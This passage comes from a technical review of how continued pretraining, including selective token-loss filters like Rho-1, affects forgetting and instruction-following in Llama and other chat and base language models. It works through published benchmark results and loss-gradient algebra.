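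Accuracy on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting point. The models became steadily better at predicting encyclopedia text about medical terms throughout the run, so they were learning medicine even while their accuracy fell. For OpenLlama, the group repeated the training five times and found the drop statistically significant. The eventual gain was small, from 36.2% before training to 37.4% after all 50 billion tokens. Runs on legal and general text produced the same drop and recovery.

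Guo and colleagues borrow their explanation from the work on images. It splits each update into two parts:

$$G = \alpha\,G_{\text{plasticity}} + (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{stability}}$$

The plasticity part reduces the loss on new material, and the stability part preserves old abilities. Early in training, the plasticity part is larger and old abilities decline. As they do, the stability part grows and performance recovers. In the image experiments, the stability part came from old training data mixed in with the new. The medical runs had no such mixture, but medical text is ordinary language and contains some general knowledge, so learning to predict it also exercises the model's general abilities. The group reasoned that scores on common-sense questions should therefore follow the same V-shaped curve, and the results matched this prediction.

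Guo and colleagues also link the dip to instruction-following, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They found that early in training, the bottom five layers of OpenLlama changed more than 1.35 times as much, relative to their original weights, as the top five. They associate the top layers with high-level and task-specific knowledge, and infer that those layers lacked the stability gradient needed to preserve instruction-following. But a smaller change in the top layers could just as easily mean that their contents survived. OpenLlama and TinyLlama were base models, and no test in the study measured instruction-following separately.

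A chat model's lost abilities may not recover in the same way. Medical articles train a model in grammar and common sense, but not in answering a user and then stopping. The Llama 3 8B results are consistent with this concern. Between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, the base model regained part of its strict GSM8K score, while the chat model's kept falling, from 65.4% to 55.4%. But those runs ended at 1 billion tokens, a fifth of the period over which Guo and colleagues recorded an initial decline, so the chat model might still recover later. A longer run with regular IFEval measurements would settle the question.

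### Low forgetting in recent domain models

Harmon and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion from nearly 30 pairs of models, comparing each model before and after some form of further training. To study continued pretraining on a domain, they compare Qwen2.5 base models with the Coder and Math models built from them.

Their measure counts individual questions instead of comparing averages. An average can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly after it. On multiple-choice tests, some of those changes come from lucky guesses, so the measure subtracts an estimate of them:

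$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

Here a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Guessing would account for (0.2 / 3) × 0.3 = 2% of the answers, which leaves 13% as forgetting, more than the 10-point drop in average accuracy.

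By this measure, the four Coder models (3 to 32 billion parameters) forgot between 6.4% and 8.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter Math model forgot 12.9%. Harmon and colleagues call anything below 10% low and 10% to 20% moderate. These percentages are of all the questions, including those the base model couldn't answer. As a share of the questions the base models could answer, the Coder models forgot about 9% to 13% (the largest model forgot the smallest share), and the Math model forgot 21%.

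These figures come from few-shot prompts. With zero-shot prompts in chat format, the same models appeared to forget much more. For example, a Coder model asked who was president of the United States might respond and then continue with code that sometimes contained the answer. Harmon and colleagues treat this extra forgetting as spurious because the model still has the knowledge. After inspecting the outputs, they attribute it to weaker adherence to instructions and formats.

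That decision is sensible in a study of knowledge, but it removes the failure that matters to a technician who wants three bullet points. The zero-shot results come from models that started as base models, so they don't show how much a chat model would lose, but they point in the same direction as the Llama 3 8B scores.

### Reconciling the results

The choice of starting model explains much of the disagreement. A base model has little instruction-following ability to lose, even if the same training might damage that ability in a chat model.

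The choice of training text also matters. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six base models on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. They used either 6 billion tokens of higher-quality text or 40 billion tokens with a looser quality filter. Every model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of its original score. However, only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new collections had not appeared in earlier ones. The rest were pages that the models might already have seen in some form. The paper also reports the best of several learning rates for each model, which makes continued pretraining look somewhat safer than it would be on a first attempt.

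A set of maintenance manuals contains much less of this accidental repetition. Harmon and colleagues found that broader data also reduced forgetting in models fine-tuned on worked reasoning, a different kind of training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model showed 17.7% forgetting after training on code problems, compared with 8.4% and 12.6% after training on two broader mixtures. Code-trained models in that comparison often embedded their answers in Python, so part of the measured forgetting was again a failure to answer in the required form.

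Later tuning can hide or undo damage. When Guo and colleagues applied an improved continued pretraining recipe to the Llama 3 8B base model, its average score on medical questions fell slightly. After fine-tuning on the training questions for each test, the same model averaged 76.7%, compared with 69.8% for a model that had only the fine-tuning. About three quarters of that advantage came from one test, MedMCQA, but continued pretraining had still added something useful that wasn't visible in the scores before fine-tuning. Öncel and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3.1 8B kept its new knowledge of current events through a full round of instruction tuning, although further preference training slightly reduced it. Developers who instruction-tune last may never notice how the raw text would have affected an existing chat model.

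Differences in testing explain most of the remaining disagreement between studies. Studies that rely on multiple-choice questions and few-shot prompts find continued pretraining fairly safe. The only detailed results for a Llama chat model show a large loss on IFEval and on tests that require a strict answer format.

### Llama and other model families

Some evidence suggests that Llama models are unusually fragile. In their survey of earlier work, Harmon and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison by Yıldız and colleagues in which continued pretraining improved most models and only the Llama 2 models got worse. Harmon and colleagues also rate forgetting as high in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, the 2024 study of the Llama 2 7B chat model.

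In a newer and closer comparison, Öncel and colleagues asked their six base models true-or-false questions about events before each model's knowledge cutoff, to test whether old knowledge survived. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed and the approximate size of each model's original training set.

| Model | Original training tokens | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
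| OLMo2 7B | 4.2 trillion | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2 1B | 4.2 trillion | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | up to 9 trillion | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | up to 9 trillion | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 |

The Llama models had the worst net results because they gained less than the others, not because they forgot more. They lost between 8.5% and 10.4% of the answers, compared with 9.3% to 13.1% for OLMo2 and Gemma. The pattern was similar on multiple-choice questions about the same period, where the Llama models lost 1.6% to 10.8% and the others lost 4.0% to 11.7%.

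Öncel and colleagues suspect that the Llama models gained less because their original training was so long. Models with more training tokens per parameter tended to improve less on recent events, although Llama 3.1 8B didn't fit the pattern. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because the comparison covers six models that also differ in data and architecture.

Learning and forgetting rose together in all the model families. Across 191 measurements, a model lost about 0.6 previously correct answers for each one it gained, on top of a fixed loss of 2.5% of the questions. At the highest learning rates, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B lost about as many correct answers as they gained, while Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma lost more than they gained. A comparison between families can therefore change with the learning rate.

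All six were base models, and none of the tests resembled IFEval. Zhang and colleagues trained chat models from two families. Full training on the RepliQA articles reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score to 0.2, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 28.7 before training and 28.8 after. But the learning rates they tried for the Qwen model were ten times lower than those for Llama, the models differ in size, and each result comes from a single run. A fair comparison would require training chat models of similar size from several families on the same text, trying the same range of learning rates on each, and measuring IFEval before and after. No published study appears to have done this.

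## What changes when tokens are left out of the loss

Continued pretraining on a billion tokens of news, with every token in the loss, removed about half of the Llama 3 8B chat model's IFEval lead over the base model. A token filter could make such damage worse or milder because it changes which tokens the weights adapt to. Part of the answer follows from the formulas. Experiments on fine-tuning and on pretraining from scratch provide evidence about some of the rest, but several steps remain conjecture.

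### Which tokens excess loss picks out

A token's excess loss is the log ratio of the reference model's probability for that token to the chat model's. It can be high because of domain knowledge, since a reference model trained on maintenance manuals will predict "impeller" better than a chat model that has seen few of them. It can also be high because the chat model has a chat habit that the reference model lacks.

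Averaging over the possible next tokens shows that the score can't tell the two apart. If q is the true distribution of the next token at some position in the manuals, the average excess loss there is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When the reference model predicts the manuals almost perfectly, the second term is close to zero, and the average excess loss is the chat model's distance from the reference. SLM therefore tends to select positions where the two models differ most, whatever the reason.

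Suppose that a chat model ranks words exactly as its base model does, but also gives probability s to ending its turn. Every word's probability is then multiplied by 1 − s. Measured against the base model, every word at that position has the same excess loss:

$$e = \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}}{(1-s)\,p_{\text{base}}} = -\log(1-s)$$

If s is 0.8, a word with a probability of 0.10 in the base model has a probability of 0.02 in the chat model, so its excess loss is 1.61. That would have ranked second among the ten tokens in the earlier example, where an excess loss of 0.1 was enough for a token to be selected. Training on the word raises its probability and lowers the probability of stopping.

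The outcome depends on the reference model, as these invented figures for the same position show:

| Reference model | Probability of stopping | Probability of the actual word | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| Chat model after training on raw manuals | 0.40 | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| Model trained on conversations | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0 |

The second row is a risk for a team that starts both models from the same checkpoint, as Lin and colleagues did. If that checkpoint is a chat model, training one copy on curated manuals could weaken that copy's chat habits. The filter would then favour tokens that weaken those habits in the other copy too.

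A reference model trained on conversations might protect the habit of stopping at the end of an answer, because the excess loss is close to zero where both models expect to stop. Lin and colleagues trained the reference model for their general run on instruction data, but they used it to select tokens for a base model. The protection would be limited because training on the selected tokens still changes weights that the chat behaviour relies on. The reference model would also need the same chat template as the model being trained. If it had learned to end its answers with a different token, its loss at these positions would be similar to a base model's.

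There seem to be no published measurements of how often a Llama chat model predicts a stop token in the middle of raw text. It may do so rarely, because the text has no template markers around it. Other habits, such as favouring bulleted lists or closing with an offer of help, may also be rare there for the same reason.

SLM ranks the tokens again in every batch, which limits the effect. Once the chat model is no more likely to stop than the reference model, its tendency to stop no longer adds to the excess loss. CLM keeps the positions where the model might stop in the loss throughout training. With a base model as the reference, SLM might therefore remove the habit of stopping sooner than CLM would, but the training pressure against it would ease only once the habit had largely gone.

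### The push on the end-of-turn token

To predict the next token, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For the actual next token x, this gives the loss and its gradient:

$$\ell = -z_x + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

Here y_v is 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so the actual token's score rises in proportion to 1 − p_x, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its probability.

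Raw text normally never has end-of-turn as its next token, so training on it only pushes the end-of-turn score down, and the push is strongest where the model gives end-of-turn the highest probability. In the example, the model gives end-of-turn a probability of 0.80 and the actual next word 0.02. The push is therefore −0.80 on end-of-turn and +0.98 on the word, with the remaining −0.18 spread over all other tokens. A step of size one in this direction would lower the probability of end-of-turn to about 0.61 and raise that of the word to about 0.09.

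A falling score doesn't always mean a falling probability, because each probability depends on all the scores. For a small step, the change in the end-of-turn probability is proportional to

$$p_{\text{eot}}\left(\sum_v p_v^2 - p_{\text{eot}} - p_x\right)$$

The sum of squares can't exceed the largest single probability, so if end-of-turn is the most probable token, the bracket is negative and the probability of end-of-turn falls. If another wrong token dominates, the probability of end-of-turn can rise slightly.

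The algebra so far covers only the scores at one position. A real update changes weights that the model uses at every position, and it is unknown how much changing the scores in the middle of a manual affects the scores at the end of a chat answer.

CLM exerts the same kind of push. A ratio shows whether SLM concentrates it:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean } p_{\text{eot}} \text{ over selected tokens}}{\text{mean } p_{\text{eot}} \text{ over all tokens}}$$

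If selection is independent of whether the model expects to stop, R is 1 and the average push is the same under both methods. If the filter keeps every position where the model expects to stop, R reaches its maximum of 1/k, which is 1.67 when the selection ratio k is 60%. If it drops all of them, R is zero. A team can calculate R on a few batches before training, and a value well above 1 would be a reason to change the reference model.

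Llama 2 is a partial exception. Its chat version ends answers with the same token that marks the end of a document in pretraining, whereas the Llama 3 chat models have a separate end-of-turn token. If the training software puts the end-of-document token after each manual, CLM always trains Llama 2 to predict it, but SLM does so only when the filter selects it. The filter may skip it because the end of a document is often hard for both models to predict.

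### The extra weight on each selected token

At a selection ratio of 60%, each selected token counts 1.67 times as much as under CLM. With plain gradient descent, this would have the same effect as raising the learning rate for those tokens by two thirds. The damage to chat behaviour grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving them 1.67 times as far would cause about 2.8 times the damage.

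Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which largely cancels this effect. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, it changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes 1.67 times as large, so do m and √v, and the factor cancels. A weight whose gradient is always 0.3 and one whose gradient is always 0.5 both move by almost exactly η per step. Gradient clipping, which shrinks gradients above a fixed size, can leave a small difference if it affects only some of the steps.

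The factor of 1.67 is therefore unlikely to cause serious damage. The choice of tokens can still matter, because Adam moves a weight furthest when its gradients agree from one batch to the next. If gradients from the selected tokens agree more than gradients from the full text, the weights could move further under SLM. Averaging over fewer tokens could also make the gradients noisier, which would have the opposite effect. Comparing the total weight change in otherwise identical SLM and CLM runs would show which effect is stronger.

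### Evidence that dropping hard tokens protects other abilities

Results for token selection are more encouraging in fine-tuning experiments. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama 3 8B chat model on 374 Python programming problems using LoRA. Scores on four other tests fell by an average of 34.7% relative to their starting values. GSM8K fell the most, from 72.6% to 18.5%.

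They then left tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 out of the loss. A token's perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gives it, so this excluded tokens with a probability below 0.4, roughly a fifth to a quarter of all tokens. With this mask, the average change on the other tests was close to zero (−0.2% to +1.9% in the paper's tables), and the programming score improved slightly.

Fine-tuning with the mask also preserved instruction-following. The model's IFEval score was 73.7% before fine-tuning, 68.8% after fine-tuning on all tokens and 73.8% after fine-tuning with the mask. The starting score is about twice the 35.3% that Jindal and colleagues reported for the same model, probably because of differences in prompting, so only the changes are comparable. A learning rate 200 times lower also kept the score at 73.7%, without any mask. At the higher rate, fine-tuning on all tokens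 even raised the score of a Gemma 2 chat model with about two billion parameters, from 57.6% to 60.2%.

The mask worked partly by keeping the model close to its original weights. The size of the weight change in the Llama model was 17.75 without the mask and 0.55 with it. But the direction of the change seems to matter too, because when Wu and colleagues trained on all tokens and used dropout and weight decay to limit the change to between 0.54 and 0.75, scores on the other tests still fell by 3.5% to 11.2%. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions worked nearly as well as the mask, with scores falling by only 0.2%.

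These results don't carry over directly to SLM, because the two rules select different tokens. In the earlier ten-token example, a perplexity limit of 2.5 (a training loss of 0.92) would keep tokens 1, 3, 6, 8 and 10, whereas SLM kept tokens 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. Both rules drop tokens 4 and 9, which neither model predicts well. But the perplexity rule also drops tokens 2, 5 and 7, which SLM ranks highest. The chat model predicts these three tokens poorly, and the reference model predicts them better.

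SLM might still provide some of the same protection. Masking only tokens with a perplexity above 1,000, about 6% of the total, reduced the Gemma model's average fall on other tests from 38.2% to 2.9%. SLM will also drop such tokens if the reference model can barely predict them either, but it will rank them near the top if the reference model has learned to predict them from the curated manuals.

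### Tokens that contradict a confident prediction

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, looked more closely at which hard tokens cause forgetting. A token can have a low probability because the model spreads its probability over many tokens or because it concentrates it on a different one. They call the second case a "confident conflict". For example, the model might give "ball" a high probability where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". In a pilot experiment, masking tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated forgetting.

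Because a hard mask also discards useful training data, they developed a softer version. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most probable predictions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned three chat models on 19,000 mathematics solutions and averaged the results over three runs. The IFEval scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entropy-weighted fine-tuning |
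|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 81.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| GLM4 9B | 74.4 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 78.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

Average mathematics scores were within about a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. None of the models was from the Llama family, and they were trained on answers to prompts, which resemble a chat model's normal output much more than raw manuals do.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to very large gradients. The softmax formula supports only part of this. If the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.02, the gradient on that token's score has a magnitude of 0.98, whether or not the model is confident in another token. The overall gradient on the scores has a length of about 1.27 if one competing token holds 0.8 of the probability, compared with 0.98 if the rest is spread thinly over many tokens. The larger difference is that when the model is confident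 in another token, most of the downward push falls on that one established prediction.

A chat model is in a similar situation when it assigns a high probability to stopping but the training text continues. Excess loss ignores entropy, so if the reference is a base model, SLM could select the tokens that Diao and colleagues would suppress. This is the strongest reason to suspect that SLM's token selection could worsen forgetting, but it combines an algebraic argument with fine-tuning results, and no one appears to have tested it in continued pretraining.

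Avoiding hard tokens can make a task harder to learn, because some of those tokens contain what the model needs. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) found that giving more weight to easy examples preserved general abilities. When the researchers applied the same weighting to individual tokens, a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model struggled to learn grade-school mathematics. They suspect that the method suppressed tokens that were rare in pretraining but essential to the task. *InfoSFT* (2026) gives the most weight to tokens that the model predicts with medium confidence, as a compromise. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes several other rules, including one that masks low-probability tokens to stop the model from overfitting to wording that could easily have been different.

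*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports results for the base Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge, the harder counterpart of ARC-Easy. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 44.5% to 72.8% but lowered scores on four other multiple-choice tests by an average of 6.6 points. With token masking, accuracy rose to 76.4% and the average drop on the other four tests was 1.5 points. A stricter setting almost eliminated that drop but improved ARC-Challenge accuracy less. These results show that leaving tokens out of the loss can reduce forgetting, but they provide little evidence about instruction-following.

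### Easy tokens as an anchor

SLM also drops tokens that both models already predict well. Under CLM, training on those tokens might help preserve existing behaviour. If the next token is a comma and the model gives it a probability of 0.95, the loss gradient on the comma's logit has a magnitude of only 0.05. If other updates reduce that probability to 0.50, the magnitude grows to 0.50, and the larger gradient tends to restore the original prediction.

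SLM removes this restoring force only temporarily. As the chat model gets worse at predicting the comma, its loss on that token rises from 0.05 to 0.69. A reference model that still gives the comma a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, so the excess loss is now 0.64 and the filter will probably select the token again. An easy token can therefore drift only until its excess loss reaches the cut-off, provided the reference model still predicts it well.

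The rise in loss on unselected tokens that Lin and colleagues measured doesn't settle how far easy tokens drift in practice, because many of those tokens were hard to begin with. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of removing easy tokens more directly. They fine-tuned the Gemma 2 chat model on the programming problems with different quarters of the tokens masked:

| Tokens masked | Change on other tests (%) | Change on programming (%) |
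|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2 | −25.2 |
| Random quarter | −8.6 | −15.6 |
| Easiest quarter | −7.9 | −18.7 |
| Hardest quarter | +0.4 | 0.0 |

Masking the easiest tokens caused much less forgetting than masking nothing, whereas it should have caused more if those tokens were an important anchor. But masking random tokens helped about as much, which is hard to explain unless the run without a mask was unusually bad. The paper gives three different figures for that run's change in programming score, from −15.5% to −25.2%. The safest reading is that the experiment does not support the anchor idea.

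A model can also retain some of what it has learned about a subject long after tokens on that subject are removed from the loss. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when they began masking medical tokens. Masking that began 40% of the way through training was about one-tenth as effective at suppressing medical ability as masking from the start.

The easy tokens in a manual are mostly punctuation, line breaks and word endings. If leaving them out of the loss has any effect, it is more likely to be malformed or repetitive text than a failure to stop, because these tokens would not have taught the model to end an answer.

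### What a dropped token still does as context

In SLM, a token left out of the loss still serves as context for later tokens. The gradient from any later token in the loss also reaches the computations that processed the dropped token, so the model can still learn to use that token even though it isn't trained to predict it.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated a token's role as a prediction target from its role as context by corrupting about 10% of the training tokens. In one version, the corrupted token was only a target, and the model still read the original token when predicting what followed. In another, the corrupted token was only context. Some replacements were random, and others were plausible words chosen by a small language model. The paper measured damage as the increase in loss on clean text.

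Plausible replacements did less damage than random ones when used as targets, but more when used as context. This held for GPT-2-large and SmolLM2 models trained from scratch, and for Qwen3 base models in continued pretraining. A random word is a poor target because nothing in the preceding text predicts it. A plausible but wrong word is easier to predict, but it misleads the model about what comes next. In tests that varied these properties separately, a better fit with the preceding text always helped a token as a target, but helped it as context only if the word also suited the text that followed.

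Excess loss measures a token only as a prediction target, since it compares two predictions of the token itself. A wrong but plausible part number in a scanned manual could be left out of the loss and still, as context, worsen the model's predictions of the next sentence.

Yuan and colleagues also masked the loss on plausible replacements, using their exact positions, but this repaired none of the damage. GPT-2-large ended up slightly worse than without the mask, and SmolLM2 about the same. Keeping the loss on those tokens but marking each corrupted position in the input repaired about 40% of the damage in both models. An SLM filter is not given the exact positions, so it is unlikely to do better than the mask on this kind of error. However, the experiment measured loss on ordinary text and did not involve chat models.

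Selective language modelling (SLM) leaves some tokens out of the loss but keeps them in the context, so a chat model trained on a manual still learns from the selected tokens around them. If the filter drops the first token after the end of a paragraph, the next few selected tokens still teach the model to continue in the style of a manual. This follows from how SLM works, but how much it weakens instruction-following is unknown.

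Rathi and Radford compared masking with removal, which replaced each medical token with a placeholder so that the model could neither read the token nor learn to predict it. Removal suppressed medical ability more strongly, and restoring it by fine-tuning took roughly four times as many tokens as after masking. The masked models had evidently learned something from reading medical words they never had to predict. After chat training, the filtered models answered general instructions about as well as an unfiltered model, although some of their medical answers repeated the same text in loops.

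Replacing the excluded tokens with placeholders would be a poor fix for SLM. The medical filter removes words on one subject, whereas SLM at a 60% ratio excludes 40% of tokens throughout the text from the loss. Replacing that many would make a manual nearly unreadable and leave the model little context to predict the rest.

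## Experiments with token selection on Llama-family models

No published experiment found so far measures zero-shot instruction-following or repetition in a Llama chat model after continued pretraining with SLM. Neither the claim that SLM damages such a model nor the claim that its filter protects the model has therefore had a direct controlled test. Researchers have continued pretraining Llama chat models without a token filter and Llama base models with one. They have also applied token filters to instruction data, and the only IFEval scores for models trained with a filter come from that work.

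### Chat models without a filter, base models with one

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, used LoRA to continue pretraining the chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 9,000 recently revised Wikipedia articles. After each pass over the articles, they tested the models on zero-shot questions, including 1,500 multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects. Accuracy on the unrelated questions dropped in the first pass under every training strategy except one that penalised departures from the original model's predictions. The loss on the articles kept falling throughout training.

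One of those strategies was a crude form of data selection. Before each pass, it removed the articles about people and places whose facts the model had already learned. The chat model's accuracy on unrelated questions still fell. Removing an article also removes it as context, which SLM doesn't do, so a token filter might have a different effect. But SLM also concentrates training on what the model has yet to learn, and doing that here did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

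The same group trained the 1B model for 100 passes over 100 articles. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell sharply within the first five to ten passes and never recovered. This is some evidence against the idea that a chat model regains its abilities with longer training, although repeating 100 articles is a harsher test than one long pass over fresh text.

For base models, the best evidence beyond the original SLM paper comes from the BLADE experiments, in which Wang and colleagues re-implemented Rho-1 (the name most later studies use for SLM's selection rule) as a baseline. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B and 13B on 5 billion tokens of OpenWebMath with a selection ratio of 60%. The reference model was as large as the model in training. These are the average few-shot scores on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, in percent:

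| Model | Before | CLM | Random 60% | Rho-1 | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.4 | 33.8 | 32.3 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.1 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 52.5 | 54.4 |

Rho-1 beat CLM by 7.3 points on the 7B model, whereas Lin and colleagues gained only 0.9 points on the same model with the much smaller TinyLlama as the reference. The larger reference model may explain much of the improvement, but the training data also differed. Training on a random 60% did slightly worse than CLM, so the gain did not come from using less data.

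Rho-1 scored lower than CLM on MMLU-STEM, with 30.1% against 33.4% for the 7B model and 41.6% against 44.4% for the 13B model. Lin and colleagues saw a similar drop in their Llama 2 run. In all three runs, the filter raised the average mathematics score but lowered the score on MMLU-STEM, which tests broader science knowledge, by about three points. A reference model trained on worked solutions might well give little weight to the tokens that carry such knowledge.

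Wang and colleagues chose base models because a heavily optimised model might have too little room to improve. These runs, like the original ones, therefore provide no evidence about instruction-following.

### Filters for instruction data

In instruction tuning, the loss normally covers the whole response, but several methods restrict it to selected response tokens. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) treats unhelpful response tokens as wrongly labelled training data. It scores each token by excess loss, as SLM does, but ranks tokens across the whole dataset instead of within each example, so a poor example can drop out of the loss entirely. A second version splits the data into five parts. It trains the reference model on the first part, uses that model to filter the next part, trains it further on the remaining tokens, and repeats the filtering and training for each later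 part. The reference model from the last round is the final model.

*ssToken* (2025) avoids the need for a separate reference model by comparing the model in training with an earlier copy of itself:

$$\text{REL}_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p_{\text{earlier}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

This "retrospective excess loss" is high for tokens that the model has already begun to predict better. After rescaling, the method averages it with a measure of how strongly each response token attends to the prompt, on the theory that tokens with stronger attention to the prompt matter more to the task.

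### IFEval scores on Llama-3.2-3B

In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these filters by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on the Alpaca instruction data, updating all the weights for three passes with the same learning rate for every method. Their own method, BRIDGE, filters the response and also shortens the prompt. It estimates which response tokens would most reduce the loss on held-out examples, uses attention to find the prompt tokens that support them, and alternates between the two selections.

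The table gives strict IFEval scores and the average of four general tests (MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and GSM8K), in percent. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Tokens in training | IFEval, whole prompts | IFEval, single instructions | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.4 | 12.6 | 45.6 |
| All | 27.4 ± 1.2 | 42.0 ± 1.3 | 39.9 ± 0.3 |
| Random | 25.9 ± 1.6 | 38.4 ± 1.7 | 44.7 ± 0.4 |
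| Rho-1 | 27.3 ± 0.7 | 39.9 ± 2.0 | 45.9 ± 0.3 |
| ssToken | 28.1 ± 0.6 | 40.6 ± 1.2 | 45.9 ± 0.4 |
| Token Cleaning | 26.4 ± 1.7 | 39.2 ± 0.7 | 45.3 ± 0.4 |
| BRIDGE | 28.7 ± 1.8 | 41.3 ± 1.1 | 46.8 ± 0.4 |

On whole prompts, Rho-1 and full tuning were practically level. On single instructions Rho-1 scored 2.1 points lower. The standard error of a difference between two three-run averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}$$

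where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For Rho-1 and full tuning on single instructions it is 1.3 points, so chance could easily account for the gap. The same goes for ssToken's lead of 0.8 points on whole prompts, which has a standard error of 0.8. Token Cleaning's deficit of 2.8 points on single instructions is more than three standard errors. But three runs give a poor estimate of the spread, and with this many comparisons one or two are likely to look large.

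The direction of the differences is more informative than any single difference. On single instructions, every filter scored below full tuning. Wu and colleagues also ran the comparison on base models from two other families, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, where Rho-1 scored 0.7 to 2.3 points below full tuning on both IFEval measures. Leaving tokens out of the loss probably makes a model slightly worse at learning to follow instructions, by roughly zero to two points.

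Rho-1 beat random selection on both measures in all three families, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is a weaker result than it looks, because the random baseline also appears to have deleted a quarter of each prompt, while Rho-1 left the prompt whole. To match BRIDGE's total number of tokens, Rho-1 had to drop more of the response instead. At the average lengths that Pang and colleagues report for their Alpaca examples (22.5 prompt tokens and 84.8 response tokens), it would keep

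$$0.75 \times (22.5 + 84.8) - 22.5 \approx 58$$

response tokens, or about 68%, which is close to the ratio Lin and colleagues recommend.

### Protection that random selection also provides

Full tuning on Alpaca damaged the model's other abilities. GSM8K fell from 28.3% to 12.1% and MMLU from 56.6% to 51.2%. With Rho-1, both rose slightly, to 29.9% and 57.2%. Selecting tokens at random gave most of the same protection, with scores of 28.0% and 56.2%. On the general average, random selection beat full tuning by 4.8 points, compared with 6.0 for Rho-1.

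The 16-point difference in arithmetic is odd, because random masking should make training noisier without changing its direction. The average gradient over the tokens a random mask keeps is, in expectation, the same as the average over all tokens. A fixed mask does mean that some tokens never contribute to the loss in any of the three passes, which might limit memorisation, and the shortened prompts could also matter, but neither is an obvious reason for such a difference. Random masking also prevented most of the forgetting in the Gemma 2 programming experiment discussed earlier, which is puzzling for the same reason.

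When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics or code, the filters again preserved general ability, but with a clearer trade-off. The general average after mathematics training replaces GSM8K with HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, while the average after code training covers the same four tests as the previous table.

| Tokens in training | MATH (%) | General average after mathematics (%) | HumanEval (%) | General average after code (%) |
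|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.6 | 45.5 | 28.1 | 45.6 |
| All | 16.7 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 42.4 |
| Random | 11.3 | 45.3 | 35.4 | 43.3 |
| Rho-1 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 35.4 | 44.1 |
| ssToken | 13.9 | 44.8 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
| Token Cleaning | 14.2 | 45.2 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| BRIDGE | 16.0 | 46.7 | 43.1 | 45.9 |

Rho-1 scored 2 points lower than full tuning on MATH and more than 9 points lower on HumanEval, both differences well outside the spread between runs. On HumanEval it did no better than random selection. Some of the protection may therefore come from learning less. Wu and colleagues measured IFEval only after the Alpaca runs, so the mathematics and code runs don't show whether a filter preserves instruction-following while a model learns something else.

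### Gains concentrated in a few benchmarks

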